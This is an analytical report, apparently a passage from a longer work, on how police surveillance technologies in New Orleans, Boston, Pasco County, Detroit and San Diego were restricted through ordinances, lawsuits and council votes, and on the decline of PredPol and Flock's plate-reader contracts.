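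The proposed ordinance would have let the police and authorised third parties scan live video for faces, as long as they filed reports. New Orleans would have been the first American city with a formal programme of this kind. Critics asked for a minimum confidence level for matches, an appeals process, and limits on use at protests (Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*). The council postponed the vote several times, and Councilman Oliver Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. His campaign said the measure needed further study, including of a new state law on federal immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

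The council does not appear to have voted on live facial recognition since. Under the last reported rules, New Orleans police may request face searches for violent crimes but have no authority to receive live alerts. Project NOLA's cameras remain in place, and in December 2025 Lagarde was still describing how his organisation collects evidence, such as how often someone sells drugs and who is armed, and passes it to the police when it seems serious enough. Withdrawing the ordinance denied the police formal permission but did not affect the camera network, and the city has no contract for the network that it could cancel.

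Unlike San Francisco, New Orleans passed a law that was too narrow from the start and saw political support for its ban collapse when crime rose. But it did have a penalty that San Francisco lacked. NACDL lists New Orleans as one of three places where a defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence that police obtained in violation of the surveillance law. The risk of losing a case gives detectives a strong reason to obey the law. However, a defendant must first learn that a face search took place, so secrecy is again a problem.

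### Boston's police and the approvals they did not seek

Boston's council voted unanimously in 2020 to ban the city from using facial recognition. The ban also stops officials from obtaining it through third parties (Caught in Southie, *Boston City Council votes to ban use of facial surveillance technology*). In 2021 the council unanimously passed a surveillance ordinance. It requires another vote before the city uses an old tool in a new way (ACLU of Massachusetts), and it covers technology the city already had. Michelle Wu, who co-sponsored both laws, became mayor later that year.

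Boston had strong political support and a law with few gaps, but the police still bypassed it. Their surveillance report for 2025, published in September 2026, showed that they had repeatedly used tools for monitoring social media without the council's approval (Miller, 2026, *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech*). Such monitoring was one of the practices that had led to the ordinance. The ACLU of Massachusetts had accused the police of using these tools to target Black people and Muslims.

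The report also described how Flock mistakenly made Boston's data available to police across the country during a trial of its licence plate readers. The department ended that trial, then began others with Motorola and Axon. "With the other companies, we don't know what they're doing," Councillor Ben Weber told Miller. Motorola also links its cameras to a national database, so changing vendors may not have removed the risk.

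The police may have had a defence for some of this, because the ordinance lets them deploy technology without prior approval in urgent circumstances. But that exception does not easily explain repeated use, or trials with one vendor after another.

Councillors had objected before, voting 6–5 in 2025 to reject an earlier police surveillance report and send it to an oversight board, according to the Massachusetts Pirate Party, which campaigned for that result. Rejecting a report expresses the council's disapproval but does not shut down any surveillance technology.

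In September 2026 Weber filed amendments with the support of every colleague except Julia Mejia. Mejia had voted to reject the 2025 report, so her absence probably doesn't mean that she sided with the police. The amendments would make three changes:

- Police would have to tell the council within 30 days when they deploy a technology under the urgent exception.
- They would have to disclose how many licence plate readers they have, and where.
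- They would have to stop using a technology if the council disapproves of it.

At the end of September the council had not scheduled a hearing. The 30-day rule would help most, because an emergency exception with no deadline lets police postpone the council's decision indefinitely. Fatema Ahmad, head of the Muslim Justice League, wanted the disclosure rule to cover every surveillance technology, not just plate readers. She also found it "really embarrassing" that the law needed a line telling police to stop when the council says no. The reported amendments include no new punishment for a department that ignores them, and given the department's record, Miller doubted how far it would comply.

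## Pasco County and Detroit: reversals won in court

Boston's councillors passed a surveillance law but have little power to punish police who ignore it. By contrast, two lawsuits ended in 2024 with settlements that federal judges can enforce. The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, promised never to revive his list of likely offenders. Detroit's police kept facial recognition but accepted strict rules on its use. Both agencies had begun to change their practices before they settled.

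### How Pasco's list worked

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, which has about 500,000 people, in 2011. He planned to use data to find likely criminals and "take them out". His office invented its own scoring system, so there was no vendor. The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted*, an investigation published in 2020, describes how the office chose people:

1. Every three months a computer scored people on their criminal records. Each arrest added points, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. So did being a suspect.
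2. The score rose further if someone missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in at least five police reports, even as a witness or victim.
3. Analysts went through the results by hand and settled on 100 "prolific offenders".
4. Analysts and commanders also picked "Top 5" offenders, whom they considered important in criminal networks. The manual gave no criteria for this choice.

Deputies then visited these people at home repeatedly, making more than 12,500 checks in five years. A total of 946 people were on the list at some point, and at least one in ten was under 18. Deputies reported on the people they visited and on those people's friends and relatives. If a visit led to an arrest, the arrest added points, so the list had a feedback loop like the one in Los Angeles's Operation LASER.

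Rio Wojtecki was 15 when the sheriff's office made him a target. He had been arrested only once, for sneaking into carports with a friend and stealing motorised bicycles, and a state probation officer was already supervising him. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about five months. One deputy threatened his sister with a citation for missing house numbers unless she let them search for him. His mother later paid $100 in fines. A former corporal told the newspaper that his team would measure the grass outside a house if the family refused to cooperate. The corporal was suing the sheriff's office at the time, but internal records support his account. A deputy wrote in one email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

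The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries, larcenies and car thefts. The newspaper found that property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and that violent crime rose only in Pasco. A few parents of listed teenagers did not mind the visits, and two appreciated the help. The newspaper found no sign that the programme targeted people by race, so the case against it did not depend on the racial bias that critics saw in Los Angeles.

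### The lawsuit against the sheriff

Four residents sued in March 2021 with the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. One had been on the list, and the other three were parents of listed children, according to the Institute for Justice (2025). Their main claims rested on three parts of the Constitution:

- **Fourth Amendment:** Anyone may walk up to a front door and knock, but the deputies' repeated visits went far beyond that.
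- **First Amendment:** The visits punished people for their family ties.
- **Fourteenth Amendment:** The sheriff had interfered with their liberty without due process of law.

The judge dismissed a fourth claim, that the programme denied the plaintiffs equal protection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, the other claims moved slowly. Mediation failed in April 2022. Both sides then asked for a ruling without a trial, and in December a magistrate judge refused both requests so that the lawyers could gather evidence about recent changes to the programme. The parties settled in December 2024, just before a three-week trial was due to start and almost four years after the suit began.

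By then the programme had been over for more than a year and a half. In early 2023 the sheriff's office told the court that it had stopped keeping the list and making the repeated visits, according to the Fund for Investigative Journalism's *Tampa area sheriff drops controversial intelligence program*. Publicity alone had not ended the programme. The newspaper's reporters won a Pulitzer Prize in June 2021, but the next month WUSF's *After making few changes, Pasco Sheriff continues controversial policing tactics* (2021) reported that the programme was still running. In 2022 a spokeswoman said of the programme, "we will not apologize", according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

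The lawsuit is probably why the sheriff stopped. A judge has less reason to ban something an agency has already stopped, so his lawyers had good reason to recommend it. But the sheriff also faced a federal investigation into his use of school records and a separate suit over documents he had withheld, and these may have contributed.

The settlement still mattered because the sheriff could have changed his mind. RedState's *Florida Sheriff's Office Discontinuing Pre-Crime Intelligence Program After Slew of Lawsuits* (2023) reported that, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer, agency staff had testified they could restart the programme if they thought it necessary. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) bars the sheriff from returning to a "substantially similar" process of listing people and visiting them repeatedly without suspicion, but he may still analyse criminal records for other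 purposes.

In *Case Closed*, a statement for the Institute for Justice, Wilson (2024) announced that the sheriff had admitted three kinds of constitutional violation. The agreement does state that checks at the plaintiffs' homes exceeded the deputies' right to knock and interfered with family association and liberty. But it also states that the sheriff "denies liability" and that the judge had found nothing unconstitutional in the written policies. Wilson's reading is fair for these four households but goes too far for the programme as a whole, because no court ruled on how deputies had applied the policies, and another sheriff could still defend a similar list.

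The plaintiffs received $105,000 between them, or about $26,000 each if they divided it equally, and had to cover their own legal fees.

### How Detroit's police arrested Robert Williams

Detroit bought facial recognition software from DataWorks Plus in 2017 and used it for almost two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in the city. Police searched with an image from the shop's grainy security video, and the software flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photograph as a likely match.

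Police then put Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showed it to a person who had not been in the shop during the theft and had to compare the pictures with the thief on the video. That person chose Williams. A detective asked a magistrate for an arrest warrant, and the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says he left out facts that showed how weak the case was. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. He was the first American publicly known to have been arrested because of a false face match.

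The line-up added little to the evidence from the face search. Face searches find lookalikes, so even an innocent match will resemble the culprit. When someone then has to pick the face in a line-up that looks most like the culprit, the innocent match is much more likely to be picked than the five other people, whom the software did not choose. In Williams's case, the person choosing had also relied on the same poor video as the software.

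### Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff

Detroit police had made a similar mistake before. In July 2019 they arrested Michael Oliver on his way to work and jailed him for more than two days, accusing him of snatching a phone. A detective, whom Williams later sued as well, had searched with a distorted image that did not clearly show the culprit's face, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, which should have helped rule him out.

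The third known case came after the city had adopted a policy. In January 2023 a man stole a driver's car at gunpoint, apparently with a woman's help. The next day the woman returned the victim's phone to a petrol station, where a camera recorded her. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a search with her image produced 73 candidates. An examiner narrowed them down to Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice. The victim then picked Woodruff from a photo line-up.

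This line-up avoided the worst faults of the one in Williams's case, because the victim had spent hours with the woman and the photograph of Woodruff was not the one the software had found. But the photograph was eight years old, and the line-up still depended on resemblance. Police had another lead. The day before, a man they had caught driving the stolen car had identified the woman as "Trinidad", a Facebook friend of his.

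When officers brought Woodruff in, the detective saw at once that she was the wrong person, because she was eight months pregnant, but could not get the warrant cancelled that day. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to the hospital after her release that evening. The court dismissed the charges three weeks later.

### What Detroit agreed to

Williams sued in April 2021 with the ACLU and a law school clinic. At first he had wanted only an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes the settlement, in which the city admitted no liability. Its main rules are:

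- **Line-ups:** Police need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a photo line-up. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may take part. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and none may come from a face search.
- **Corroboration:** Police may not arrest someone or request a warrant on the basis of a face match alone, or a match plus a line-up. They need other reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records, and written approval from two commanding officers.
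- **Disclosure:** Warrant requests must include a report on the search. It describes any problems with the image and says how many other photographs of the person were in the database. If there were several and the software picked only one, the match may be weak.
- **Past cases:** The department had 180 days to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a match. It had to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

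The rule on corroboration is stricter than the law appears to require. Woodruff's suit failed in August 2025, more than a year after the Williams settlement, because a magistrate had signed the arrest warrant and she could not show that the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. Judge Judith Levy still called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". The ACLU argued that the face search had tainted the line-up. Levy found the group's concerns about the technology compelling but did not rule on the argument, because Woodruff's lawyers had not adopted it.

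A facial recognition match is easier to challenge when no other evidence supports it. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his suit against a Florence detective. Osorio says the detective violated department policy by relying on facial recognition alone. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

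### What has happened in Detroit since

Detroit's police ran 115 facial recognition searches in 2020, about 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. All nine were for Black men, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025).

The department credits the new rules for the decline in searches, but the decline must have begun before the settlement. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 50 searches by the time the settlement took effect in late June 2024, but they ran only 28 in the whole year. The department had already tightened its policies after Woodruff's arrest, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The settlement made these changes hard to undo. Williams's suit may have encouraged the earlier changes too, since it had been under way for nearly two years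 when police arrested Woodruff.

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches that violated policy in 2025, and none in 2026 up to mid-February, the latest date it covers. These are the department's own figures, and they would miss any search that an officer concealed. The department told BridgeDetroit in April 2026 that it had completed the review of past cases, but it did not immediately provide the findings. It also has no figures on how often face searches have led to arrests or convictions, so nobody can say how many crimes the old searches helped to solve, or how many now go unsolved.

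No wrongful arrest from a face match has come to light in Detroit since Woodruff's, though with nine searches a year there are few chances for one. Such arrests have continued elsewhere. In July 2025 US marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee grandmother at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026)). She alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026)). Detroit's rules, which apply only in Detroit, would have prohibited that.

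### What it takes to sue

| Plaintiff | Suit began | Suit ended | Money | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Pasco residents | March 2021 | December 2024 | $105,000 | Programme may not return |
| Michael Oliver | September 2020 | August 2024 | $110,000 | None reported |
| Robert Williams | April 2021 | June 2024 | $300,000 plus legal fees | Limits on searches, line-ups and arrests |
| Porcha Woodruff | 2023 | August 2025 (lost) | None | None |

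A lawsuit needs a person who knows what happened and can show that the police caused it. Pasco's families knew because deputies kept coming to the door and sometimes explained why. Someone stopped in an area that PredPol flagged can't show that the prediction led to the stop, since the officer might have been there anyway. This may be why these suits concern lists of people and false face matches, while campaigners have fought place-based prediction mainly through councils and commissions.

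Who pays for the lawyers also matters. Oliver asked the court to make police disclose image quality and error rates, but his case ended with a payment. A person who has lost wages and faces years of litigation has good reason to accept money and drop other demands. Williams and the Pasco families had lawyers from organisations that wanted to change police practice as well as win compensation for their clients.

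After the wait, a successful plaintiff gets protections that a court can enforce, which publicity and audits do not provide. Detroit cannot weaken its new protections for four years, and if it breaks the agreement, Williams's lawyers can go back to the judge. A new police chief can't simply drop the rules, as a chief could drop the department's own policy. But the court's power to enforce them ends in June 2028, after which the department needs only its civilian board's approval to loosen them. American suits like these also tend to settle narrow disputes, whereas some European courts have struck down laws authorizing police data systems.

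### Why the vendor does not pay

Public money paid for every settlement in the table. Detroit's council approved the $300,000 for Williams, and an insurance fund for Florida sheriffs paid the Pasco plaintiffs. The Pasco plaintiffs had no vendor to sue. Williams did, but he sued only Detroit, its police chief and the detective.

The main reason is that these plaintiffs used Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. An officer who makes an arrest plainly has that authority, and a city can be liable if its policies or poor training caused the violation. A company that licenses software to the police is harder to sue under this statute because it does not make the arrests.

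A plaintiff could try to sue the vendor under state law for selling a defective product. The company would reply that its software only suggests candidates and that officers decide whom to arrest. It could cite the warning on Detroit's forms that a match is "not to be considered a positive identification". This defense is reasonable when officers skip the checks, but weaker when they carry them out and still arrest the wrong person because the software gave them a convincing lookalike, as happened with Woodruff.

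Detroit spent about $2.4 million on facial recognition, and its settlements with Williams and Oliver cost another $410,000 before legal fees. None of the reported settlements required the vendor, DataWorks Plus, to contribute. Detroit had already stopped paying for facial recognition in 2022, two years before it settled with Williams, though a vendor can still lose a customer over wrongful arrests. Detroit police can now also request searches from the Michigan State Police, which offers them to forces across the state.

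## San Diego and the cancelled licence plate readers

San Diego's council ended its police department's use of licence plate readers in a single meeting on 16 November 2026, whereas Robert Williams spent more than three years in court to win limits on facial recognition, which Detroit's police still have. San Diego's officers lost access to the readers the next day. The police credited the readers with helping in more than 420 arrests, and the same council had voted to keep them less than a year earlier. It was the second time in about six years that San Diego had switched off a network of street cameras.

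### What Flock sells

Police using Flock Safety's plate readers can load a list of wanted plates and receive an alert when one passes a camera, or search the stored records to find out where a car has been. An officer without a plate number can search by make, colour or features such as a roof rack. A newer AI tool accepts descriptions in everyday words. TechSpot reported that critics now object to the company's AI features as well as to plate reading.

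Much of the product's value comes from sharing records between police departments. A detective who can search only local cameras will lose a stolen car once it leaves town, so departments have good reason to share, and each subscription becomes more useful as more of them do. *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Flock has cameras in 49 states and that police agencies access the data through its platform. A council that approves a few dozen cameras to investigate local car thefts may therefore be adding its residents' trips to a database that police in other states can search.

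The ACLU estimates that 80,000 to 100,000 Flock devices make more than 20 billion scans a month, Common Dreams reported. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so the estimate works out to roughly 70 scans per vehicle each month.

Outside agencies searched San Diego's licence plate records nearly 13,000 times without authorisation between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, according to Tamrat. That is about 650 searches a day. Mayor Todd Gloria blamed a configuration error that had let other agencies in California run searches. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) lists the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among those agencies. The police chief, Scott Wahl, called it "an honest miss". He may well be right, but if so, a single mistaken setting was enough to give federal immigration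 officers access to the city's records.

Other sharing is deliberate. In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the neighbouring city of El Cajon, alleging that it had broken a 2015 state law by sharing plate data with federal authorities and with police in more than two dozen other states.

### From parking sensors to police cameras

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on its first camera network, streetlights with built-in cameras and sensors that its Sustainability Department wanted for tracking traffic and free parking spaces. The city put up about 3,000. The police took well over a year to realise that the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by the immigrant rights group PANA. In 2018 officers began using the footage to solve crimes, including a deadly shooting at a restaurant.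 One camera recorded a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and the footage later helped to convict the deputy.

Residents had never had a chance to object to police use of the cameras, because the city had bought them for something else. Civil rights groups, privacy advocates and technology experts formed the TRUST SD Coalition to oppose that use. By late summer 2020 the whole network was off. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) also dates the shutdown to nearly three years before August 2023.

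The council then passed a surveillance ordinance in August 2022. The ordinance gave departments a year to hold community meetings and get the council's approval for the technology they already owned.

The first technology approved under the ordinance was another set of streetlight cameras, this time with plate readers attached. On 1 August 2023 the council approved police use of both at 500 locations, and on 14 November it approved the contract. By then the proposal had been under discussion for nearly eight months, according to the San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023). The city signed a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, and Flock provided the plate readers as a subcontractor.

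So the ordinance did not stop San Diego from buying cameras again, three years after public anger had ended the first network. But it did make the city be open about what it was buying, so nobody could mistake the new cameras for parking sensors. In January 2024 the council substantially changed the ordinance. KPBS (2024) reported that Gloria had pushed for much of the loosening because he thought the law was too broad. The council still had to review each technology every year, though, and opponents of the plate readers used those reviews to challenge them until they won.

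### The case for the readers

In December 2025, the police told the council that the licence plate readers had helped with more than 600 investigations and led to more than 420 arrests since 2024, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Officers had recovered at least 20 guns and 440 stolen vehicles, and they valued the stolen property at $5.8 million. Vehicle theft had fallen by 20 percent between 2023 and 2024.

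Gloria argued that the readers also make policing less intrusive. He wrote in Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader* that they alert officers only when a vehicle is linked to a crime, which spares other drivers unnecessary stops. He pointed out that the city deleted its data after 30 days, logged every search and did not share it with immigration agencies. Even opponents on the council accepted that the readers worked. Sean Elo-Rivera said he would not deny their effectiveness "if you are watching everyone, all the time".

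These numbers are good evidence that detectives found the readers useful. They are weaker evidence that police would not have solved the crimes without the readers, because an investigation counts even if the plate record only confirmed what a witness had said. The stolen car figure is the most convincing because a camera can spot a stolen car that no officer is looking for, although police recover many stolen cars without cameras. The 20 percent fall in vehicle theft is the least convincing, because the city was still putting up the cameras in 2024 and vehicle theft fell across the country that year.

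Arrests can also be mistakes. In *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, Marx and Hargrove (2026) reported that a San Diego man spent a month in jail for a crime he did not commit after police misinterpreted a plate reader hit. He had been five miles away.

Independent research supports the police's case less strongly than their own figures do. In 2011 the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues published a randomised trial from two neighbouring police forces in Virginia. The forces sent patrol cars with plate readers to some crime hot spots and not others, and the researchers found no measurable drop in crime where the cars went. But that trial tested whether a few mobile readers deter crime. San Diego bought hundreds of fixed cameras that keep records detectives can search later, and those records could help solve crimes even if the cameras deter no one.

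Researchers can now run a better test by comparing cities that cancelled their readers with similar cities that kept them, using the share of car thefts and robberies that police solved before and after the cancellations. If the readers help as much as police believe, that share should start to fall in the cities that cancelled, relative to the others.

### How the council's majority changed

Opponents needed five votes on the nine-member council to end the readers, and six to override a veto by the mayor.

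| Date | What happened | Members for ending the readers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The council votes 5–3 to keep the readers | 3 |
| June 2026 | An attempt to cut the $2 million contract from the budget fails | 4 |
| 13 October 2026 | Stephen Whitburn withdraws his support | 5 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert withdraw theirs | 7 |
| 16 November 2026 | The council votes 7–0 to end the readers, with two members absent | 7 |

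Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, said his reason was that residents feared federal officers were using Flock cameras to find people to deport, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS report that PANA reposted. His argument required only that people feared San Diego's data was reaching ICE, whether or not it was. The mayor could answer that the city did not share data with immigration agencies, but after the 13,000 searches many residents had little reason to rely on that. The ACLU's local foundation had also sued the city over the cameras in September.

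On 12 November, *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed the scandal that swayed the other two members. In 2025, internal affairs was investigating an officer accused of starting a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. Investigators had the plate records searched for his personal car and for hers, but the search did not show the two cars near each other. Location data from his patrol car later showed it at her home, so the department could have answered its question from its own vehicle records.

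NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that an officer "may have misused cameras" to track a domestic violence victim. This wording suggests stalking, but the officer was one of the people investigators were tracking. A more sinister case had come to light in San Jose two months earlier. *San Jose officer fired for using Flock cameras* (Kirkwood, 2026) reported that police there fired an officer for allegedly using Flock data to help a relative find a domestic violence victim.

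San Diego's police searched for the woman's movements even though nobody suspected her of anything. They had a reasonable defence. An officer who exploits a victim he met on duty commits serious misconduct, and the department maintained that its policy allowed plate searches in such investigations. It had used them in six such cases. The police union also objected, on behalf of officers, and demanded that the city stop using Flock in administrative investigations. It later told its members that the city had agreed.

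Campillo had defended the readers in June, but he now said that their use on an officer and a member of the public "calls the entire program into question". His was the sixth vote, enough for the council to override a veto. The next day Gloria promised not to issue one. He had said in October that limiting the readers would be "making life easier for criminals", but by November a veto would probably have failed.

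Immigration enforcement did more than the scandal to end the programme, because Whitburn's switch had given opponents a majority a month earlier. Without the scandal, the council would probably have voted against the readers at its usual review in December, and Gloria might have vetoed the decision. The scandal ruled out a veto and led the council president to bring the vote forward.

Cost mattered less. The contract cost about $2 million, less than 0.3 percent of the $718.7 million budgeted for the police. In June, when the council was struggling to restore library and recreation centre hours, opponents proposed cutting the contract but still could not find a fifth vote. There is also no good evidence that the election on 3 November changed anyone's position. Whitburn switched three weeks before it, and Campillo and von Wilpert switched when the scandal broke.

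Expert advice from the city's Privacy Advisory Board had even less effect. In November 2025 the board recommended that San Diego stop using Flock, and a week later the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to disregard the recommendation. The council came to agree with the board a year later, but only after federal policy and a scandal had made its advice popular.

### What the city switched off

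By noon on the day after the vote, every San Diego officer except two administrators who were closing the system down had lost access to the plate records. The city is keeping records that officers had already saved as evidence and is due to delete the rest. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had disconnected its services. Ubicquia will take down the cameras at no cost to the city. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers, according to PANA.

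The council withdrew its authorisation for the technology itself, so the police can't replace Flock's plate readers with another vendor's unless the council approves them. In a separate 5–2 vote, the council also ended the streetlight cameras. The two dissenters had opposed the plate readers but were willing to keep ordinary video. The council renewed dozens of other police technologies the same evening.

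Neighbouring agencies can still record San Diego's drivers with their own plate readers, and they keep the records for longer. At the end of 2025 the county sheriff and the cities of Chula Vista, Carlsbad, Oceanside and Coronado could keep plate data for a year, and Escondido for two years. The network that San Diego shut down had one of the shortest limits in the county. San Diego detectives might also ask a neighbouring force to run searches for them, as San Francisco officers did after their city banned facial recognition.

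### How many cities have cancelled

San Diego acted late in a wave of cancellations that began in 2025. EFF's *Procurement Power* (2025) reported that at least 23 places ended or rejected Flock programmes that year, and called council control over purchases the year's most effective anti-surveillance strategy. The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cancellations between 2021 and August 2026, 165 of them in 2026.

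Other counts are lower. breached.company (2026) cites a count of more than 90 places since January 2025 by DeFlock, a project that maps the cameras, which includes places that rejected Flock before installing anything. Secure Justice's count is the best guide to the scale of the wave because it runs later into 2026, although the group wants the number to be large. It still ends before the autumn, so it leaves out the votes in San Diego and League City.

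Michigan Public reported in February 2026 that Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, while the company puts the number at 7,000. The 214 cancellations amount to only 3 or 4 percent of its police customers.

Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki told TechSpot that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one, but the company did not say how many new customers it had. If the ratio applied to all 165 cancellations, Flock would have gained about 1,650 cities in under eight months, about a third of the 5,000 communities it says use its products. Growth that fast is possible but would be remarkable. Flock may be leaving out cities that cancelled before their contracts expired, which would make the ratio look better.

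The cities that left varied politically. Fear of immigration enforcement drove many of the local campaigns, but Republican officials have also turned against the cameras. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said they violate citizens' privacy, and several Florida sheriffs then ended their contracts, according to The Record. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners had a constable unplug and cover three readers.

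Few of these places decided that the cameras were useless. Stieber reported that Tempe, Arizona, turned its system off in late summer 2026 while crediting it with helping the police. Lee (2026) reported in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* that Mountain View, California, cancelled after learning that outsiders had gained unauthorised access. By contrast, several departments had dropped PredPol because they thought it did little for them. Plate readers are the stronger case of cities giving up AI that their police valued, usually because officials no longer trusted the people who could search the data.

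### Flock's changes and the cities that changed vendor

Some cities tried to fix the system before abandoning it. Santa Cruz, which had banned predictive policing in 2020, restricted data sharing with agencies outside California and added filters to block searches that mentioned ICE, the Border Patrol or immigration. Its council still voted to end the contract for its eight cameras, according to Fortune (2026). A filter on search terms is weak protection because an officer can get past it by typing a vaguer reason.

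Flock made larger changes in 2026, cutting the default time for keeping data from 30 days to seven and making auditing mandatory, Common Dreams reported. The ACLU replied that making such a system fully protect civil liberties would be "a difficult, if not impossible task".

The shorter limit is an improvement because police who search a week of someone's trips learn much less about that person's habits than police who search a month of them. But the limit is only a default, so a department may be able to choose a longer period. Auditing helps less than it seems to. Audits can catch searches that break a department's rules, but San Diego's police believed their rules allowed the internal affairs searches. An auditor who applied the department's reading of the policy would have approved them.

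Other cities have kept plate readers but changed supplier. Denver cancelled its Flock contract and in March 2026 awarded a new one to Axon, a rival that also sells body cameras and Tasers. Boston's police began trials with Axon and Motorola after Flock exposed their data. Changing vendor makes sense if a city objects to how Flock handled its data and the new contract gives the city firmer control over sharing. It doesn't help residents who object to police keeping a record of where they drive. Counts of cancelled Flock contracts probably include Denver, so fewer places must have given up plate readers altogether than have left Flock.

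## What happened to the companies

Denver kept paying for plate readers but switched vendors from Flock to Axon. PredPol, which sold place-based prediction, planned to shut down at the end of 2023, so that may be the one product whose sales fell instead of moving to a rival.

### How PredPol lost its customers

PredPol grew out of academic research that received more than $1.7 million from the National Science Foundation, and private investors added $3.7 million between 2012 and 2014, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The Justice Department also gave grants for predictive policing to at least 11 cities, several of which used PredPol.

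The Markup identified 38 American police agencies that had used PredPol's software since 2018. By late 2021 only 15 were still paying for it, and two of those had stopped using it. The company had renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called "predictive policing" a "misnomer" and moved the business towards software for monitoring patrol officers.

Local opposition explains few of these departures. In at least six cities, campaigners didn't know their police used PredPol. Only one of the 38 agencies, in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial pattern of the forecasts. Several others said the software wasn't useful or that they couldn't tell whether it worked. Police in Tracy, California, said it "was not the program that we thought it was". Departments may have had other motives, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that organisations often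 drop algorithms for financial reasons they don't announce.

### What the leaked forecasts showed

Outsiders could not study PredPol's forecasts across the country until the company left them on an unsecured server. Reporters found 7.4 million forecasts through a link on the LAPD's website, and The Markup and Gizmodo analysed them together. They kept only American agencies with at least six months of forecasts and removed forecasts made outside contract dates, which left 5.9 million over nearly three years. The reporters then compared the number of forecasts in each neighbourhood with the demographics of its residents.

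Neighbourhoods with more forecasts tended to have more Black, Latino and low-income residents. In Elgin, the software made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for one low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away.

The audit could not establish what officers did with the forecasts. In 11 cities that supplied arrest records, areas with many forecasts had high arrest rates, but the rates were the same on days with and without a forecast. The software was probably sending officers to places they already patrolled.

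MacDonald dismissed the analysis as based on reports "found on the internet" and called the data incomplete and erroneous. He objected that the files for at least 20 departments included forecasts made after their contracts had ended, but the reporters had already removed those. He argued more persuasively that the forecasts followed reported crime and so sent police to protect the people most at risk.

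PredPol's founders had studied this problem in 2018, using data from Indianapolis, and found that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods up to 400 percent more than white ones. They also tested a change that spread the forecasts more evenly but made them less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. This is a serious concern, since people in a neighbourhood with many burglaries may want more patrols, but reported crime exaggerates some of the differences. According to federal surveys, white victims report violent crime less often than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more report crimes 12 percent less often than people earning $25,000 or less.

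The audit also weakened PredPol's usual answer to the feedback loop argument, which was that the company did not forecast drug crime. Four agencies had used its software to forecast drug crime. MacDonald said the company advised against this but let customers decide. The police chief in one of the four, Piscataway, New Jersey, did not recall this advice.

### The Plainfield test

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol's software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. This accidentally made it possible to test the software's forecasts without patrols affecting the result.

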